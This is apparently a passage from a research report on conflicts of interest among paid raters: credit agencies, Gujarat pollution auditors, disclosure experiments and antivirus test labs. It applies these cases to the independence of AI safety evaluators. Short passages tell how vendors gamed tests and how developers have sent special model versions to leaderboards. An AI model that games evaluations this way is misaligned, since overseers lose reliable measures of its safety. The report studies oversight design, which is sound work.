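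S&P has always rejected this account. When the US Department of Justice threatened to sue over its 2007 ratings, Standard & Poor's (2013) answered that its analysts had acted in good faith, that almost everyone had failed to foresee the fall in house prices, and that other agencies had independently given the same CDOs the same ratings. S&P settled the case for $1.375 billion in 2015.

The defence about house prices has some merit, because a shared mistake about the economy would have made even honest ratings look inflated, but it doesn't explain why two departments of one agency made different assumptions. The point about other agencies is weaker than it sounds, because agreement between agencies may not be independent confirmation. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs rated by Moody's and S&P, found that the two agencies often disagreed considerably about a deal's risks yet typically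 arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. Agencies adjusted their results upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

Economists disagree about how much ratings shopping contributed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had dropped the stricter agencies. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. Griffin and Tang's draft found no clear link between the number of raters and downgrades after adjusting for the year of issue. In any case, a second rating gave buyers little protection.

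### Ancillary services

Agencies also sell advice, including rating assessments, in which they tell a company what grade it would get if it made a certain acquisition or bought back its shares. S&P introduced its version in 1997 and Moody's in 2000. In 2001 the chief executive of Fitch said his company had not done so because once an agency has promised a grade, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch launched its own version in 2002.

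In 2010, India required credit rating agencies to disclose their sales of other services to firms they rate. Before then, it was hard to study whether such sales affect ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses the disclosures for 2010 to 2015. Its data cover 7,083 firms, of which 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them.

Baghai and Becker compared the grades that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that was selling services to the firm graded it about 0.3 notches higher than the others did, and the difference grew with the amount paid. The gap was much larger in a simpler comparison between firms, where those that bought services had grades about three notches higher than others in their industries. Most of that gap probably reflected real quality, because AAA firms bought services far more often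 than weak firms did.

The gap was about a full notch among firms whose raters disagreed and that had a grade just below an important regulatory cutoff, such as the cutoff for investment grade. This estimate needs some caution because Baghai and Becker chose these firms partly by their ratings.

Firms that bought services from the agency defaulted more often than other firms with the same grade, and the difference grew with the amount they had paid. If their higher grades had reflected something good the agency learned while advising them, they should have defaulted no more often than the others.

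The study's weakest point is the direction of causation. Its main estimate depends on firms that were rated by several agencies but bought services from only some of them, and such firms may be unusual. A firm might also give its consulting work to whichever agency already rated it most generously. The default figures show that the grades were too high, but not whether the payments led to the leniency or rewarded it. This hardly matters to the reader of a rating, since an agency that expects a reward for leniency has much the same incentive as one that has already been paid. Baghai and Becker stress that they found no evidence of firms buying grades outright.

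According to Business Standard, the agencies respond that firewalls separate their rating business from their other businesses. These firewalls were already in place during the period that Baghai and Becker studied. A firewall can stop an analyst from learning about a particular contract without changing what benefits the company as a whole.

Other ties between agencies and the companies they rate are also associated with more favourable ratings. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) found that agencies favoured the issuers that brought them more securitisation business. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than their observable finances would predict, but did not default less. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two shareholders that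 held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's, and found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those shareholders had large investments more favourably than S&P did. Pressure on an agency may therefore come from its shareholders as well as from issuers.

A small American study by Butler and Cornaggia found no significant relation between the fees issuers paid and the ratings they received. Baghai and Becker point out that its margins of error were too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one they found in India.

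### Evidence for reputation

The best-known evidence in the rating agencies' favor comes from a Federal Reserve paper, *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004). Covitz and Harrison studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P, together with the prices of the issuers' bonds. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please a client, investors would notice the trouble and sell, so the bond's price would fall well before its rating did. Covitz and Harrison tested whether the extent to which the market anticipated downgrades fitted agencies that protect their clients or agencies that protect their reputations. They concluded that conflicts of interest had no important influence and that reputation was the main motive.

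This evidence deserves weight because it draws on many rating decisions and on prices that neither agency controls. But it tests the timing of rating changes, and an agency could rate a bond slightly too high from the start and still downgrade it promptly when the issuer's finances worsened. The sample also covers only corporate bonds from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was just beginning to grow. Corporate bond ratings are the easiest for outsiders to check, so the result fits the theory that reputation keeps agencies accurate when readers can verify a rating, but it tells us little about CDOs.

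### Analysts who change jobs

Two studies of analysts who leave for better-paid work seem to contradict each other. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. It found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, judging by other agencies' ratings of the same firms, but found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other firms.

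*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) examined whether the prospect of a job at an investment bank makes analysts better or worse at their work. An earlier draft followed 245 analysts between 2000 and 2009. Those who eventually moved to investment banks gave more accurate ratings, on average, than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Banks seem to hire analysts for their skill, which gives analysts who want those jobs a reason to rate accurately.

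Two exceptions in Kempf's findings resolve much of the contradiction. The departing analysts were no more accurate than others when they rated securities that their future employers had underwritten. In the 2017 draft, optimism improved an analyst's chances of being hired only at banks whose issues the analyst had recently rated. So the prospect of a new job may improve an analyst's work in general but distort the ratings that concern the new employer.

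Kempf's emphasis on the average result is reasonable, because future employers accounted for only a small fraction of the securities these analysts rated. The exception for future employers matters more for an AI evaluator, because only a handful of developers build the leading models.

### What reform changed

The crisis led to many new rules, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response, left the payment model in place, and issuers still pay for their ratings. Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014 and $1.1 billion from its other division, where profits were growing faster.

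Instead, regulators mostly worked around the conflict. A 2009 amendment to a US rule forbids agencies from rating products that they or their affiliates helped design. Baghai and Becker doubt that this is easy to enforce, because ordinary feedback during a rating also tells an issuer what to change. India chose to require disclosure. Earlier reforms had limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, as Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes. Rating agencies have faced no comparable limit.

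There is little evidence on what these reforms achieved. Baghai and Becker found their gap after India's disclosure rule had taken effect, so disclosure did not eliminate it. Disclosure may have reduced the gap, but there are no figures from before the rule for comparison. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, is more encouraging. S&P's and Moody's grades were higher after Fitch gained market share, much as Becker and Milbourn had found for companies, but greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate grades to win business.

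PPI, an American think tank, defends the decision to keep issuer payment, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage-backed securities and CDOs in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a fairly weak test, because ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be far too high, and a fund that may hold only AAA bonds depends on the level of the ratings as well as their order.

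The stronger argument for issuer payment is that investors have interests too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. An insurer that must hold more capital against low-rated bonds would like a risky, high-yielding bond to have a good grade. More generally, when regulation attaches a benefit to a high grade, whoever pays for the rating may want one. Other research finds investor-paid ratings more precise on the whole, so this doesn't make the two models equally bad.

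### What carries over to AI

The result most likely to hold for AI is that leniency was greatest where the grade mattered most to the client. Average effects on companies' ratings were small, a fraction of a notch, but they were larger around regulatory thresholds in India, in the weakest CDOs, and in the ratings analysts gave their future employers. Bias in AI ratings would therefore probably appear in the findings that decide whether a developer can release a model on schedule, rather than as uniform leniency.

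The tradeoff between access and independence also applies to AI evaluators. If issuer-paid credit ratings did become more accurate in the 1970s, it was because agencies learned more from their clients. AI evaluators that work closely with developers may likewise know more but also depend more on those developers. Ending these close relationships could therefore remove useful information along with the bias.

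The effect sizes found for bond ratings don't transfer to AI safety ratings, because part of the demand for bond ratings comes from law. AI safety ratings have no equivalent of the investment-grade line, which removes one motive to inflate ratings. Ratings can still matter without legal force. No regulation referred to Moody's first grades when they appeared in 1909, yet Bernstein and colleagues found that yields rose on bonds that Moody had graded lower than their market prices implied.

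The biggest difference is that AI safety has no equivalent of a default, which is a public, dated event defined in the contract. Nobody has agreed on which events would show that a favourable safety rating was wrong. If a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the developer can blame the user, and the rater can say that the model has changed since the test. An absence of harm also proves little, because a determined attacker may not yet have tried to misuse the model. A harsh rating can even look wrong because it led the developer to fix the problem before anyone was hurt.

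Sample size is a further obstacle to studying AI safety ratings this way. Baghai and Becker's default data contained 18,707 yearly observations of firms, 706 of which were followed by a default. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, a study needs about 2,300 ratings in each group (for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level). The few developers of advanced models will not release that many soon enough for such a study to be useful, and for the gravest harms there will ideally be no failures to observe.

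Some of the other comparisons in the bond studies do not need an outcome, and AI researchers could copy them.

| What economists compared ratings with | Who used it | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Later defaults or downgrades | Becker and Milbourn; Griffin and Tang; Baghai and Becker | None agreed |
| Market prices | Becker and Milbourn; Covitz and Harrison | None, since no market puts a price on a model's safety |
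| Another agency's grade for the same bond or firm | Jiang and colleagues; Baghai and Becker | A second rater's verdict on the same version of a model |
| The agency's own model | Griffin and Tang | Raw test scores, if the rater publishes them beside its verdict |
| Another department of the same agency | Griffin and Tang | A second team that has no dealings with the developer |

A second rater is useful for comparison only if the two rating scales can be matched, which is easy for bonds but hard for AI because AI raters test different things. Jiang and colleagues also needed one agency to change who paid for its ratings while the other did not. An AI rater that gained or lost a developer's funding could provide a similar test if it kept the same method and continued to rate the same companies as a rival whose funding had not changed.

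Comparing a rater's raw scores with its final ratings is more practical. Griffin and Tang could see that the agency kept departing from its own model in one direction without deciding how risky a CDO really was. Outsiders could do the same with an AI rater that fixed its scoring rule in advance and published every departure from it. They could see whether the departures favoured the developers the rater depended on, though they would still not know whether the rule was any good.

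## Experiments on paid auditors and on disclosure

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial that randomized who paid the auditors of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. They ran it with the state's pollution regulator. The trial gives the strongest causal evidence on what happens when the rated firm no longer chooses and pays its own rater. None of the economists who studied credit ratings could randomize who paid the rater.

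### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and report to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

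Judging by their prices, many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them only briefly.

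The trial covered 473 plants, and about half of them continued as before. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants, which could not refuse the choice. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

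Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants' readings as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it (between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit). In the re-checks, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that range, and 59 per cent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

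Not all of these errors favoured the client. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because some auditors skipped the measurement and wrote down a figure just under the limit, which was cheaper.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent of readings. Auditors of ordinary plants understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new arrangement removed about 70 per cent of that gap. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

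Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that auditors reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants in the new scheme. That difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. The same firms were able to report accurately, and they did so much more often when the arrangement rewarded it.

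Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new scheme, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The reductions came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Accurate reports had an effect because plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off more than 70 per cent of the time.

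### Which part did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the trial doesn't show that changing who pays is enough by itself. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, random assignment cut q, the added risk of losing the client through a harsh report, almost to zero, and the re-checks raised p, the chance of exposure. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose, but it also paid for the measurements.

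Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests will still skip them.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new scheme had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while ordinary plants showed no such jump. But the bonus started for all the auditors in the scheme at once, so this comparison isn't experimental. Brundage and colleagues write that an AI auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's results. The Gujarat bonus is compatible with that because auditors earned it by matching the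 re-check, whether the plant turned out clean or dirty.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300, based on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Bias without intent to deceive

Auditors in Gujarat made up numbers, but a rater can also sincerely reach the conclusion that suits its client, and then threats of punishment may not help much. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this bias in 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five deliberately ambiguous cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the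 company judged that its accounts complied with the rules 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

The gap is modest, but the pressure on the auditors was very weak, since there was no real client and nobody had to defend an opinion. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

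In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million, although those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

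Advisers on a flat fee were biased too, and neither a share in the outcome nor the hope of future business made a significant difference. In a third experiment, neither did getting to know the client. These null results are weak evidence, because each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions. Moore and colleagues also concede advisers may have repeated their public opinion in private just to seem consistent, and that nobody in the experiments faced punishment for fraud.

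In the Gujarat trial, unlike in this research, auditors became much more accurate once their incentives changed, probably because a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation. Valuing a company leaves a lot, and so does judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Re-checks and flat fees should therefore improve the accuracy of an AI evaluator's test scores more than that of its verdicts. The evaluators most exposed to sincere bias are probably those that help a developer improve its safeguards and then judge the result.

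### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict is much easier than removing it, but it helps only if readers know how far to discount what they are told. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that readers discount too little and that disclosure can also make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and gave the estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a bold note under the advice disclosed that the adviser was paid for high estimates.

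| Average result | No conflict | Conflict kept quiet | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed inflated their suggestions by a further $4, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more. Cain and colleagues propose that these advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

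The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure. The fall in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A follow-up with 261 people used real houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds and learned some of the true prices along the way. The average suggestion was about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict, $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict, and $255,000 from those with a disclosed one.

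Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. As in the original, disclosure had little or no effect on how accurate the estimators were or how much they discounted the advice. Sah found that disclosure left estimators financially worse off only when she pooled the two studies. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to estimators.

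Disclosure doesn't always make advisers more biased. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that it reduced bias when advisers thought of their work as putting clients first, and increased it when they thought self-interest was normal. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues in reply that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection is fair if most conflicted raters believe what they write. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) gave advisers reputations to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

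Some of the harm found in these experiments comes from personal contact and is less likely with a published rating. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments showing that people can trust an adviser less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to comply, because refusing would deny the adviser a known benefit. A parent reading a safety label has no adviser to refuse, but still has to work out what the disclosure implies. For *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent patients letters about their doctors' ties to industry. Patients learned about the ties from the letters, but Rose and colleagues concluded that disclosure is no panacea if patients are meant to allow for bias when they make decisions.

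Disclosure is more useful to researchers than to ordinary readers. Baghai and Becker's study of Indian credit ratings, for instance, depended on a disclosure rule. That is a good reason to require AI raters to publish their ties, even if most readers can't do much with the information.

### What a trial with AI evaluators would need

An AI version of the Gujarat trial would randomly split a set of models due for evaluation into two halves. In one, developers would choose and pay their evaluators as usual. In the other, an organiser would draw each evaluator from a list of qualified ones and pay a fixed fee from a pool, much like the central fund discussed in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). The fee would have to cover staff and computing for a thorough test. It should also be the same in both halves, because otherwise the effect of better-funded testing could look like the effect of independence.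 In Gujarat the new fee was nearly double the usual price.

Access would be harder to arrange than money. Before the draw, developers would have to agree to admit any evaluator on the list, on equal terms and for the whole trial, regardless of what earlier reports had found. Otherwise, an evaluator paid from the pool would still have to worry about being invited back.

A second team would then repeat a random share of the tests, without knowing the first team's results or who had paid for them. In one way this is easier than re-measuring pollution, because a plant's emissions can change between visits but a developer can save a copy of the model. The model's answers still vary from run to run, so both teams would need to run each test many times. If every test has a known one-in-five chance of being repeated, each repeated test can represent five in the analysis. *Transport-Safe Evaluation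 of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar method for using human reviewers to check AI models that grade other AI systems. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions for the unchecked cases are poor.

The second team would also have to check the ordinary evaluations for comparison. These checks would be hard to keep secret if the team had to ask the developer for access each time, so developers could deposit a copy of every model with the organiser at the start. To detect sincere bias, a separate panel could read the raw results with the names of the developer, evaluator and payer removed, and write its own verdict to compare with the published one.

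Such a trial could be fairly small if the effect were large. To detect a fall in false reports from 29 to 6 per cent, as in Gujarat, it would need about 40 independent re-tested reports in each group (for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance level). For an effect half as large, it would need about 210 in each group. Both numbers are far smaller than a study of rare failures would need.

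However, reports on models from the same developer are not independent of one another, and only a few developers make the most advanced models. The organiser could count tests for different dangers separately, or include the many smaller companies that build products on those models. But smaller companies have less power over evaluators, so including them might understate the problem.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials of how AI affects its users, advises researchers to avoid combining several changes in one treatment and to state their hypotheses before collecting data. An evaluator trial could follow this advice by randomizing separately which evaluators are told to expect re-tests and which are paid from the pool. Testing whether the two measures work only together, as Duflo and colleagues suspect, would require several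 times as many reports. The guidelines also call for researchers to disclose support from AI companies, including free access to models, and this trial would almost certainly need such support.

The trial could also record whether developers fixed the problems that evaluators reported, or delayed a release because of them. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. If nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI developer, more accurate reports might not make its models safer.

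## Case records from antivirus tests, VPN reviews and privacy seals

Consumer security software resembles AI safety more than bonds or factories do, because buyers pay for protection and can't see how good it is. Someone whose antivirus program reports nothing for a year doesn't know whether it stopped every attack, missed several or never faced one. Buyers therefore rely on raters, and those raters need products, fees or commissions from the companies they judge.

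Court papers, a regulator's charges and statements by testing laboratories show several ways in which ratings of antivirus software, VPNs and privacy practices have gone wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because an unchallenged rating leaves no such record, whether the rater was honest or not.

### Qihoo 360 and the antivirus labs

An antivirus program uses one or more engines to recognise malicious software. Labs measure how much of this software the program catches, how often it flags harmless files, and how much it slows the computer. On 30 April 2015 three labs, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them products set up differently from those its customers used.

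Qihoo's program offered four engines. In their joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, the labs reported that every copy Qihoo submitted had an engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. The versions available to users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite default settings, which most people never change. The labs' data indicated that these defaults gave considerably less protection and were more likely to raise false alarms.

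Computerworld reported that the labs had received the software from Qihoo because it wasn't widely available outside China. Qihoo had also posted the test configuration on parts of its websites that looked public, so downloading a copy there wouldn't have exposed the difference. The labs found the difference by examining the versions that ordinary users got. Qihoo confirmed that the default settings differed only after the labs had asked several times about outside engines. It also acknowledged other changes for the tests, such as sending the program's online queries to servers closer to the labs.

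Qihoo denied cheating. In a statement reposted on MQL5, a website for traders, it said that it had declared the configuration to the labs and that they had confirmed it. It said it had left the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, it also argued that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their products for Western labs because people in China behave differently online. These explanations might account for the two configurations, but users who chose the product for its test score still got a different configuration from the one tested.

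The labs withdrew every certificate and ranking that Qihoo had received that year. This was a commercial penalty, since AV-TEST encourages companies to use its certificates in their publicity. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating, stripped of rankings* (2015) reported that Qihoo had been among the top six in AV-TEST results released that March. Qihoo responded by leaving all three labs' tests, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. By October 2017 it had returned to AV-TEST, which issued separate certificates for the default engine and for a version using engines from Avira and Bitdefender, so buyers could see which configuration had earned which result.

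The labs were vulnerable because they depended on Qihoo for access to the product they tested. There is no sign that they wanted to favour Qihoo, so this is a case of a rated firm deceiving its raters, not of lenient raters. AI developers have likewise sent special versions of models to leaderboards. An AI rater has a harder job than the antivirus labs did, because the developer usually runs both the tested model and the public one on its own servers and can change either without notice.

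During the investigation, Qihoo accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar tricks. The labs found markers containing the names of test labs in both companies' software, but no evidence that the markers gave either product a significant advantage. Qihoo's products contained similar markers.

Within days, however, AV-TEST caught Tencent cheating in a different way. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, described the method in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. The lab became suspicious when Tencent's product got much faster from one month to the next. AV-TEST measured speed by running a set of ordinary programs, and Tencent's scanner recognised those programs by their file names (for example, AcroRd32.exe) and skipped them. When AV-TEST renamed the files, Tencent's performance fell significantly.

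The three labs found the shortcuts in all recent public versions of Tencent's products, according to their statement in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, so testing a copy bought in a shop would not have exposed the cheating. AV-TEST exposed it by changing a detail that should have made no difference to a product without the shortcuts. An AI rater can similarly reword test questions, without changing their difficulty, to check whether a model was trained on the originals.

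### NSS Labs and the right to publish

NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, sold security vendors private tests of their products and kept the results confidential. It also ran public group tests, at no charge to vendors, in which it rated each product Recommended, Neutral or Caution.

In April 2016 the vendor CrowdStrike hired NSS to privately test Falcon, its software for protecting companies' computers. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the work, partly because the tests had identified legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS did more testing, and while the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also include Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike declined to take part, so NSS obtained the software through another company.

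CrowdStrike sued NSS on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a large security conference, and asked the court to stop publication. It argued that its contract with NSS ruled out a public test. It also accused NSS of taking trade secrets and of inducing a customer to break CrowdStrike's standard terms, which forbade customers to let third parties use Falcon and banned "any competitive analysis". NSS answered that it had used nothing from the private tests. It also said it had never had to click to accept the standard terms, so it couldn't have known what the customer had agreed to.

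In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block NSS's report. The court was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information, and it found no trade secrets in the report, which described how Falcon performed against various threats but not how it worked. If the other company had broken CrowdStrike's terms, blocking the report would not undo the breach.

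The court also agreed with NSS that letting vendors stop publication whenever they disputed a method would put NSS's business in jeopardy, whereas CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public. It cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop customers from assessing a product's performance.

The ruling gives AI evaluators only limited reassurance. The court decided in three days, without full evidence, and didn't strike down CrowdStrike's terms. It accepted that NSS hadn't known what the other company had agreed to, but an AI evaluator usually has to open an account and accept the developer's terms itself. A ruling that lets an evaluator publish one report also doesn't require the company to supply its next product.

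NSS published its results, including a poor grade for Falcon, the day after the ruling. The court called the data "likely true" in 2017, but NSS retracted the results in May 2019 as part of a settlement with CrowdStrike. NSS also apologised, and Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes its statement that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

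A rater can therefore resist pressure from a rated firm and still be wrong. NSS may also have given way to pressure in the end. The settlement's terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much NSS had changed its mind about the evidence and how much it just wanted to end the lawsuits.

CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization". The phrase reflects a suspicion that a tester which sells private tests can gain by publicly treating companies that don't buy them harshly. NSS announced its public test during talks about more private testing, which is consistent with that suspicion but equally consistent with a plan to cover every important product. NSS stated in its report that it had received no payment for including Falcon, but that doesn't rule out the suspicion, because the pressure would come from the private business.

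### The dispute over testing standards

In September 2018 NSS sued three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), to which both vendors and testers belong. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. It also alleged that their licences "purport to prevent competitive or comparative testing of their products", according to the complaint as quoted by SecurityWeek.

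NSS objected to the standard itself because, as TechTarget reported, the draft required testers to tell AMTSO's vendor members in advance how they would test. NSS compared this to handing out the answers before an exam. Tencent's conduct gives that comparison some support. But advance notice also lets a vendor point out that a tester has set up its product wrongly, as NSS later admitted it had done with Falcon.

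The US Department of Justice intervened over who controlled the standard. American law gives bodies that write standards some protection from antitrust claims, provided that no single interest dominates them. AMTSO claimed this protection while conceding that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the department urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. It warned that when one group holds most of the votes, a standard can win even a 70 per cent majority without real consensus.

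The court never ruled on that argument. In August 2019, in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims but allowed NSS to amend them. NSS dropped the case that December. NSS Labs (2019) explained that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" and that vendors were working better with testers. Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), presented the withdrawal as a response to their latest motion to dismiss. The case shows that vendors could outvote testers on testing rules, but no court decided whether they had organised a boycott.

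### Why paid testers sometimes publish bad results

Security testers commonly earn money from the vendors they test. NSS sold private tests, and under AMTSO's standard, testers should disclose related services they offer to participants. Even so, the three antivirus labs revoked awards from two large companies, and NSS published a poor grade for a recent client. Some features of the market seem to let testers afford such decisions.

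One factor is the number of clients a lab has. Schwabe, a law firm involved in the NSS case, pointed out that vendors outnumber testers both in the market and in AMTSO. A lab with twenty clients of equal size loses 5 per cent of its income when one leaves in anger, while a lab with four loses 25 per cent. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, having many clients reduces V, the value of keeping any one of them. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models lack this advantage.

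A testing lab's clients are also rivals. If the lab inflates one vendor's score, the others look worse, and their engineers can take the product apart and prove the score is wrong, which makes exposure more likely. Rivalry could have the same effect in AI, since developers can test one another's public models, although they can't see a rival's internal safeguards or unreleased versions.

It also helped that the three labs punished Qihoo together. If AV-TEST had acted alone, Qihoo could have kept advertising its results from the other two. CrowdStrike did have other labs to cite after its dispute with NSS, and it directed buyers to AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, which had certified Falcon, according to SecurityWeek. Those labs may have tested Falcon properly, but when a vendor recommends labs that rated its product well, buyers can't tell whether it chose them for their competence or for their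 favorable ratings.

An antivirus lab can often get the product without the vendor's help. In its 2014 tests of Android security apps, AV-TEST (2015) always used the latest publicly available version at its default settings. A vendor can't easily punish such a lab by withholding the next version, unless the product's licence forbids testing.

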